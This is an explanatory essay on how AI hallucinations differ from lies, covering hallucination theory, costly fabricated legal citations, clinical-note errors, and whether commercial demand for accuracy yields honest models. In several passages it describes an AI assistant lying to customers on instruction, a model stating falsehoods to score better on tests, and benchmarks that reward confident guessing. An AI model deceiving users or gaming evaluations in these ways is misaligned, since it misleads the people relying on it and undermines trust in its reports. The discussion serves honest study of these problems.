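# Commercial demand for factual, calibrated AI models and its bearing on AI honesty

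## What a hallucination is, and how it differs from a lie

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, and draft legal briefs and clinical notes, and the text reads well whether or not it is correct. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. These errors cost law firms, hospitals and other businesses money, so AI developers train their models to make fewer of them, and specialist companies sell tools that catch some of the rest.

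People who work on AI safety want honest models, which sounds much like the commercial goal. An honest model tells people what it takes to be true, so developers could ask it what its own actions will lead to and put some weight on the answer. We need to define these terms before checking whether the commercial effort will also produce honest models.

### How a fluent model comes to be wrong

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to learn from them what such language looks like in general. In post-training, people or other AI models rate the model's responses, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more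 likely. Raters can mark down a falsehood only if they notice it.

Spelling and matching brackets are easy to learn this way because they follow regular patterns, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photographs. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn the difference, but no algorithm, however advanced, would do well at predicting each pet's birthday from its picture. Similarly, a language model learns how birthdays are written much better than it learns which date belongs to which person.

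For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The paper attributes the model's guessing partly to tests that give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

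### The basic terms

The birthday answers are hallucinations because they are false, plausible and stated as fact. Researchers often divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the birthday answers do. Some researchers also use the word for any statement that the prompt or training data doesn't support, but here it refers only to false statements.

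Factuality is agreement between what a model says and the world, as in "Paris is the capital of France." Faithfulness is agreement between what a model says and the documents it was given, whether or not those are true. Suppose a hospital letter gives the wrong dose of a drug and a model repeats the error in its summary. The summary is faithful but not factual. If the model instead corrected the dose from general knowledge without saying so, the summary would be factual but unfaithful, which a records department might well consider worse.

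Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It can change a model's error rate a great deal while barely touching its score for right answers. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

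Ranked by right answers alone, the older model wins.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If it gives a thousand answers with 70% confidence, about seven hundred of them should be correct. A calibrated model can still have large gaps in its knowledge, as long as its stated confidence is low in those areas.

Honesty means asserting only what one believes and not creating false beliefs in others. A model that judges a business plan to be weak and tells the founder so is being honest, even if the plan later succeeds.

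Belief is the last of these words, and the most awkward to apply to a machine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test built to measure lying, gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model will answer "Paris" when asked directly, and if a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital, it will give directions to Paris. The belief shows up in related answers as well as in the direct one.

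### One question, four answers

Suppose a phone manufacturer runs a sales assistant built on a language model, and a customer asks it whether one of its phones, which is not waterproof, will survive a swimming pool.

In the simplest case, the model has the specifications right and says no. In the second, it confuses the phone with a newer, waterproof one and says yes, which is a hallucination and an honest mistake. In the third, it has the specifications right but lies and says yes, because the manufacturer has instructed it to close the sale. In the fourth, it confuses the two phones and takes this one to be waterproof, but gives the true answer, no, because it has been instructed to steer buyers towards something more expensive.

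| What the model believes | What it says | Fact-checker's verdict | Does it say what it believes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not waterproof | "No" | True | Yes |
| Waterproof | "Yes" | False | Yes |
| Not waterproof | "Yes" | False | No |
| Waterproof | "No" | True | No |

The customer, or a company auditing its assistant, can check the answers against the specification sheet. This shows which answers are true, but not why the assistant gave them. A wrong "yes" looks the same whether it came from confusion or sales pressure, and either way the phone is ruined and the customer wants a refund. Honesty depends on the last column, where the confused assistant passes even though its answer ruined the phone, and the scheming assistant fails even though its answer happened to save it.

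Hallucinations and lies also need different fixes. Giving the confused assistant the specification sheet would probably fix it, but the sheet would do nothing for the lying assistant, which already has the facts right. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, also gives different remedies for the two problems: better calibration and data for hallucination, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance measures for deception.

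All of this applies to people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. The entry's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, wanting to mislead his interrogators, tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though what he said is true.

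Checking facts can also miss deception that involves no lie. The sales assistant might truthfully reply that the phone has survived heavy rain, and the customer then goes swimming with it. Philosophers call misleading someone with a true statement paltering. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, but AI developers hold their models to a stricter standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and treats ordinary factual mistakes separately, as errors of execution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It exempts role-play and persuasive essays written on request, since both sides know that these are not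 the model's own views.

### Truthful AI and honest AI

The standard names for the two distinctions come from Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. An AI system is truthful if, whenever it says something, that thing is true. It is honest if, whenever it says something, it believes that thing. A further property, being undeluded, connects the two. For any statement S:

- Truthful: if the system says S, then S is true.
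- Honest: if the system says S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it says only what it believes and its beliefs are true. But a truthful system need not be honest or undeluded. In a later call for research proposals, Owain Evans describes a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. The system is truthful on this point but dishonest. If it said the Earth was flat, it would be honest but untruthful.

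*Truthful AI* recommends aiming for truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because an outsider can test whether a statement is true without first settling what the system believes. Honesty also has a loophole, which the paper calls strategic delusion. A system could technically satisfy the honesty condition by coming to believe whatever falsehoods were convenient to assert. This is about the best case for thinking that commercial demand pushes in a useful direction, because customers can check the same property that the paper recommends enforcing.

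But it holds only where somebody can check. Evans's call for proposals notes that future models may have knowledge that people cannot easily reproduce, which would make it hard or impossible to reward the models for true statements. Honesty would then be very valuable, and a record of correct answers to checkable questions would be at best indirect evidence of it.

Sources use "truthful" and "honest" differently, which causes some confusion. Anthropic wants Claude to be "truthful", which it defines as sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true. *Truthful AI* calls this honesty. Ren and colleagues complain of a worse confusion, in which developers present scores for factual accuracy as if they measured honesty. In their test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

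### Guesses with no belief behind them

The phone example depends on the model believing something either way, which is doubtful in the birthday case. A model that gives three different dates for Kalai's birthday on three attempts probably has no belief about it, rather than a mistaken one, and produced a date because it was asked for one.

Whether that is dishonest depends on the definition. Under the traditional definition it is not a lie, because the speaker does not believe the statement is false. The encyclopedia also quotes an older definition from the philosopher Arnold Isenberg, which requires only that the speaker *does not believe* the statement and wants someone else to believe it. A confident guess might count as a lie under that definition, if a model can want anything. Ren and colleagues put inconsistent answers in a separate "no belief" category and do not count them as lies.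 *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise uses the word only for false answers to questions whose true answer the model knows. *AI Deception* discusses another label from the literature, "bullshit", which philosophers use for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

The guess fails the honesty condition in *Truthful AI*, though, because the model said something it did not believe. Anthropic's list of honest traits similarly includes not conveying more confidence than the model has. So what customers want overlaps with what honesty requires. A model trained to abstain or say "I'm not sure" where it would otherwise have invented a birthday has become more accurate about what it knows. But that training does not obviously affect the assistant that knows water will ruin the phone and says otherwise.

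### Whether a model believes anything

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it does. Evans gives the example of a model that can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no". It is unclear whether the model knows that the answer is yes or only what different people would write. Other doubts come from experiments in which models contradicted themselves when researchers reworded a problem, or acted against the probabilities they had just stated. People do these things too, but few conclude that people have no beliefs.

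Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if assuming that it does predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a test. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of a model's answers on a case to infer its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. They allowed only a simple relation between the degree of belief and the answers, in which a stronger belief always makes the matching decision more likely.

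This worked well for highly capable models, whose predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they rank answers correctly, where chance gives 0.5. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, asking only for a probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a model's beliefs by asking. However, in the two models checked, about half of the variation in the probability given for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model followed in that run. One model may therefore hold different beliefs about uncertain matters in different runs.

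Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Telling errors from lies doesn't require settling that argument, only a working definition that a model believes what it consistently answers, or internally represents as true, when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Ren and colleagues test for consistent answers by asking about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and comparing the results with what the model says under pressure. The definition's weakness is that a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would pass for a sincere believer unless someone could read its internal state.

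A company that buys a more reliable model is paying for fewer false statements, which it can count. This leaves open whether the company also gets a model that reports what it believes.

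## How a confident error becomes a cost in law, medicine and business

A model's false answer, such as an invented birthday, costs nothing until someone relies on it. Then a court or a customer has to settle who bears the loss, and whoever bears it has a reason to pay for a more accurate model. Courts have mostly penalized lawyers for filing false citations, rather than the companies whose models wrote them. Outside court filings, the business that presented the model's output to its customers or the public has tended to bear the loss.

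### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers were handling a client's personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal case law, so they used ChatGPT. They filed a brief that cited, and quoted from, at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

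*Mata v. Avianca* is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by an AI, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the AI use. Charlotin had found about 712 cases by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

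New cases seem to be slowing, but the recent counts may be incomplete. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he may be right. But the four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If cases are counted by date of decision, those extra cases were added late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

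Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by that point in 2026. Of the 587, 158 had a dollar figure, which could be a fine or an order to pay the other side's fees. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

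In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his appeal against a client's murder conviction. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and it made up witnesses and police testimony, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender, and the appeal is still pending.

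In the same month, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. A New York federal judge went further and imposed sanctions that ended the case before him. In October he ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November a judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers for a brief from the previous year. The judge spared a third lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway.

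Judges often punish what a lawyer does after the mistake as well as the mistake itself. Castel found that the *Mata* lawyers had acted in bad faith by standing by their error. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The AFP story *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another lawyer, whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and he had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course. Part of each sum is for the lawyer's carelessness or evasion, so the sanctions are a poor measure of what the model's error cost by itself.

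An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the province's legal regulator for using AI-fabricated citations. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure in Canada. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. In one of them, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that did not exist. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, also includes suspected cases and has reached 100 for the whole UK. A senior Crown prosecutor has also cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’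 in court?* (2026), traced the error to an AI answer in an internet search.

Much of the burden falls on people who never used the AI. Opponents spend hours searching for cases that don't exist, and judges have less time for the dispute itself. Some courts now expect opponents to catch fake citations. The ethics blogger Kip Currier quotes an ABA Journal report that judges have admonished lawyers for failing to spot them in the other side's filings. One US state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

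### The price of checking twenty citations

If a model invents 1% of its citations, a brief with twenty citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case, because the chance that all twenty are real is 0.99^20, or about 82%. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in briefs on obscure points of law, which would mean fewer bad briefs with more fakes in each.

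The 1% is only an assumption, and some models have done much worse. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with twenty citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. To bring that risk below 1%, a model would have to invent fewer than one citation in 2,000.

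Checking the brief pays for itself when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the brief contains a fake (18% here), *q* is the chance that someone then catches it, *L* is the lawyer's loss if they do, and *C* is the cost of checking.

If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking whether all twenty cases exist costs $300, at about three minutes per case. Reading the relevant part of each case takes perhaps fifteen minutes, or five hours in all, and costs $1,500. These times and rates are illustrative, but the losses in the table are real sums from the American cases above.

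| Loss if someone catches a fake | Expected loss if someone always does | Chance of detection at which a $300 lookup pays | Chance of detection at which a $1,500 read pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 (median) | $546 | 55% | Never |
| $39,000 (New York) | $7,100 | 4% | 21% |
| $110,204 (Oregon) | $20,100 | 1.5% | 7.5% |

Nobody knows *q*, because nobody knows how many fakes have gone unnoticed. But a lawyer who cared only about the median sanction would have little reason to read the cases, and might not even look them up. The lawyer has more reason to check after counting what the median leaves out, such as losing the case, the client or a licence to practise. Even that calculation omits the hours that opponents and judges waste, though a court adds some of them back when it makes the lawyer pay the other side's costs.

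Looking up citations is also getting cheaper. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that lets developers check all the citations in a brief at once against a database of more than 18 million citations. If a check takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, it costs $25, which is less than the expected loss from a median sanction when the chance of detection is above 5%.

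But a lookup only shows that a case exists. Hicks lists three other kinds of mistake: a real case that doesn't support the point, a real case that a later court has overturned, and an argument that hurts the client. Catching the first takes a careful read, the second a service that tracks the status of cases, and the third a lawyer who knows the client. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents in *Leiske v. Kidd* complained of fabricated quotations. The lawyer then filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which a citation checker would not have caught.

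### Clinical notes and medical answers

Medical errors leave less of a public record than legal errors do. An opponent in court has good reason to check a citation, but a patient may never read the note that misstates their symptoms.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%. The team worked with a company that sells a scribe, and compared 18 experimental set-ups rather than auditing a product in daily use.

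At those rates, and again assuming independent errors, a thirty-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing a hallucination and an 18% chance of containing a major one. So a doctor has to read every note closely, which uses up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save. If the doctor misses an error, any harm falls first on the patient.

Public buyers have had this problem too. In May 2026, the CBC reported that an Ontario audit had found that AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors gave incorrect or incomplete information, or hallucinated (story shared on the social media feed *#aihallucinations*).

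Clinicians also put questions to models directly, and a model may build on a mistake in the question. For a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test result, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt warning them to use only validated information cut the average from 66% to 44%. The researchers planted every error and the models are now old, so a hospital should not expect the same rates today. But a tired doctor can easily mistype the name of a test, and a model that explains the result anyway makes the mistake harder to notice.

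Neither study estimated the cost of an error. The commercial case for accuracy in medicine rests on the plausible view that hospitals fear harm and lawsuits, and it is much less documented than the commercial case in law.

### When a business answers for its model

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The personal site laoujin (2026), which has notes on the harm that hallucinations do, summarises the case as "the airline owns its bot's lies". The answer was more likely a mistake than a lie, but that changed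 neither Moffatt's loss nor the amount Air Canada had to pay.

The sum was trivial for an airline, but the principle was important. A lawyer can check a chatbot's citation before filing it, but a company whose chatbot answers customers directly can't check each answer before the customer sees it. The company therefore pays for either a more accurate chatbot or the errors.

Consultancies have lost money and credibility over errors their staff could have caught, which makes these cases look more like the legal ones. Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund on an A$440,000 report after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce it, according to a news report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The data newsletter writer Dustin Cole says the report attributed made-up quotations to a real judge and misspelled her name, invented a second judge, and cited nonexistent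 academic papers. Cole also describes two reports withdrawn in 2026. EY withdrew one in which 16 of 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one about AI after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations.

A Munich regional court held Google, which built the model, responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The overviews had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, and on 28 May 2026 the court granted the publisher an interim injunction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains the reasoning. German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's false statements only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. The court treated these statements as Google's own because an overview restructures its sources into a new text and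 makes assertions that appear in none of them.

The court rejected the defence that readers of Google's overview can click through and check, because the overview reads as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. American judges, by contrast, have put the burden of checking on lawyers, who have a professional duty to verify what they file. The difference seems reasonable, but it has a large effect on developers' incentives. When users must check, a developer loses only the customers its errors annoy. Liability gives it a reason to fix errors that harm people who never used its product, such as the publisher.

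The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno points to decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar results under different laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take up the question through the Hamm case.

### Whether these losses drove the investment

The evidence that developers invested in accuracy because customers lost money is incomplete and comes mostly from legal technology.

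In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin traced how vendors described their products over time. In 2024 LexisNexis, one of the two big legal research companies, published a blog post on how its AI product "Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The post is still at the same address, but "Hallucination-Free" has become "Trustworthy". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters later spoke of reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything. UnlikelyAI, a start-up, put "hallucination-free" first on its landing page and then dropped the phrase.

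Vendors presumably led with these promises because they thought lawyers would pay for them. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, noted that none of the companies had given clear evidence for its claims, and found in tests that their tools still hallucinated. The LexisNexis promise covered only the linked citations, not everything the product wrote about them. At least one lawyer relied on it in court and was fined $3,500.

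Other companies sell the checking separately. Charlotin has built a citation checker, PelAIkan, from his work on the database. BriefGlance's *Legal Tech Fights Back Against AI’s Courtroom ‘Hallucinations’* describes another, RealityCheck, whose marketing cites the growing number of sanctions, linking the product directly to the loss. Harvey, a legal AI company, published its hallucination rate in 2024 instead of promising zero. In an article by Lerner, a legal technology reporter, Daniel Ho of Stanford urged law firms to use their purchasing power to make every vendor publish theirs, though his advice doesn't show that firms have done so. Vendors may feel more pressure from lawyers who blame them by name in court, which Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports is happening more often.

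The argument is weaker for the companies that train the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to businesses that care about accuracy, and this probably affects their research. But they have other reasons to want fewer false answers, since a model that gets facts wrong also does worse on benchmarks and writes code that doesn't run. OpenAI's public explanation of hallucination is about how tests reward guessing, not about customers' losses. Without a breakdown of research budgets or the terms of large contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of the work on reducing false answers was funded because of those losses.

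What buyers say they want is also somewhat unclear. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026), published in Fortune, reports a survey of 123 senior executives and managers. The survey came from Yen's own circle, and she founded Operator Collective, which invests in business AI start-ups. The respondents had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal and compliance work. Yet greater accuracy was not among the three things they asked for, which were tools that connect to their existing systems, AI that takes the initiative, and expertise in their particular field.

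Buyers may treat accuracy as a condition of purchase rather than a feature, and so rarely ask for it. That could reconcile these answers, but the survey gives some reason to doubt it. About 70% of respondents did not measure the effect of AI on their business, and a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. A buyer who can't measure errors may refuse to tolerate them in principle and still buy the product with the better demonstration.

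Some people close to the problem think it is small. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented hallucinations among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells AI software to lawyers, so it has an interest in reassuring them. Its count also misses fakes that nobody caught, and the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI, so the true rate among AI-assisted briefs must be higher, perhaps much higher. Still, if most firms are never sanctioned, fear of sanctions can support a market for citation checkers without accounting for much of what firms spend on AI.

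People who represent themselves account for 59% of the American cases in the database, but they have the least influence over that market. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, observes that they depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. They can lose a case over a fake citation, but they have no contract to cancel, and a vendor that sells accuracy to law firms earns nothing by helping them.

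## Why models guess when they do not know

An invented court case or refund policy does more damage than "I don't know", but models often invent an answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their theory. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

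Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining leaves gaps in what a model knows, and the model fills them with plausible text, even if all its training data was true. Later training should correct this, but developers compare models on tests that reward lucky guesses. The first part is based on a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives and has weaker evidence.

### How true training text can still lead to false answers

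The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, because a model trained on falsehoods would obviously repeat some of them. Given error-free text, a program could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from that text. But pretraining aims to produce a model that imitates language in general, and either program would do this poorly.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is judging what someone else has written. In their "Is-It-Valid" test, half the items are valid texts of the kind in the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. The test-taker has to say which are which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then states:

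error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, usually far smaller than |E|, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a sense explained below. If both corrections are small, the model's error rate in its own writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging the test items.

The proof looks separately at the two ways to misjudge an item:

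- The model labels a false text valid. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|E|. So it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.
- The model labels a true text false, because its probability is below the cut-off. Such texts make up some share of the training data, and a calibrated model spends about the same share of its own output on texts below the cut-off. There are few true texts and each has a tiny probability, so most of that output must be false. The factor of two comes in because true texts are only half of the test.

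A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. Its only mistake is on the correct date, but that date makes up half the test, so its judging error is 1/2. Since δ is zero, by the theorem its writing error is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual writing error is 364/365, also 99.7%. With spelling, a good model can tell correct from incorrect almost perfectly, so the theorem does not imply that it must make errors.

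### Facts that appear only once

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast of how often a pretrained model will make up answers about facts that follow no pattern. It uses Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed, which puts the chance that the next item will be new at about the share of items seen exactly once so far.

Suppose the training text states a birthday a million times, and 200,000 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It can only guess, and almost every guess will be wrong. This leads to the theory's best-known result, that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors fall mainly on people missing from the data, not on those mentioned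 once, whose share is used only to estimate how much is missing.

"At least 20%" is an approximation. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of one-off facts, *N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. If δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee 18%. The bound can't be made much stronger, though. The paper's supplement describes a calibrated model that remembers everything it has seen and picks random dates for everyone else, and its error rate is about *s*.

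This result depends on the assumptions that the training text is free of errors, that the questions come from the same mix as the training data, and that each answer is random, with only one way to write it. Real training text contains mistakes and real users ask unexpected questions, both of which would probably raise the error rate.

The most important assumption is calibration, which here means that the share of the model's output above the cut-off is close to the share of the training text above it. δ measures the difference between the two shares. This is separate from what a model says about its own confidence. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the shares differed, the model could score better by scaling its probabilities up or down, and training would normally make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this. GPT-4 was well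 calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The theorem does not rule out a model that always says "I don't know", because that model has a very large δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration. A model that rarely hallucinates therefore has to be badly calibrated in this technical sense, although its *stated* confidence can still match its accuracy. Whether good calibration causes hallucination depends on which kind of calibration is meant.

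Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models they could control completely, which predict each word from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed well below 100% partly because calibration worsened, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

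They also deliberately worsened calibration by training small language models on invented biographies and repeating a few of the examples many times. In one model, this cut hallucination by about 40%. But the effect depended on timing, and repeating examples late in training reduced hallucination in one family of models while increasing it in another. The reductions support the theory, but these models are tiny by current standards, and the repeated facts might appear in answers to unrelated questions.

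The theory explains invented birthdays better than it explains the invented citations that got lawyers fined. Authors publicise their work, so most books and articles appear in many places, and few of them should be one-off facts. The same is presumably true of well-known court decisions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references are a prominent source of hallucination, and suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute errors in counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to the model, which receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the count right.

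Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, but a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". A small model can also abstain well. One that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

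### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. The second part of the theory is about why it doesn't teach this more fully.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where *p* is 1/365. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because a wrong guess still loses no points when the search finds nothing.

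Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model give replies to real users a score out of ten. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations and 3 or 4 for an unhelpful one, which is probably what "I don't know" would score. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so a technique that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions can look useless, or even harmful if it also removes a few lucky guesses.

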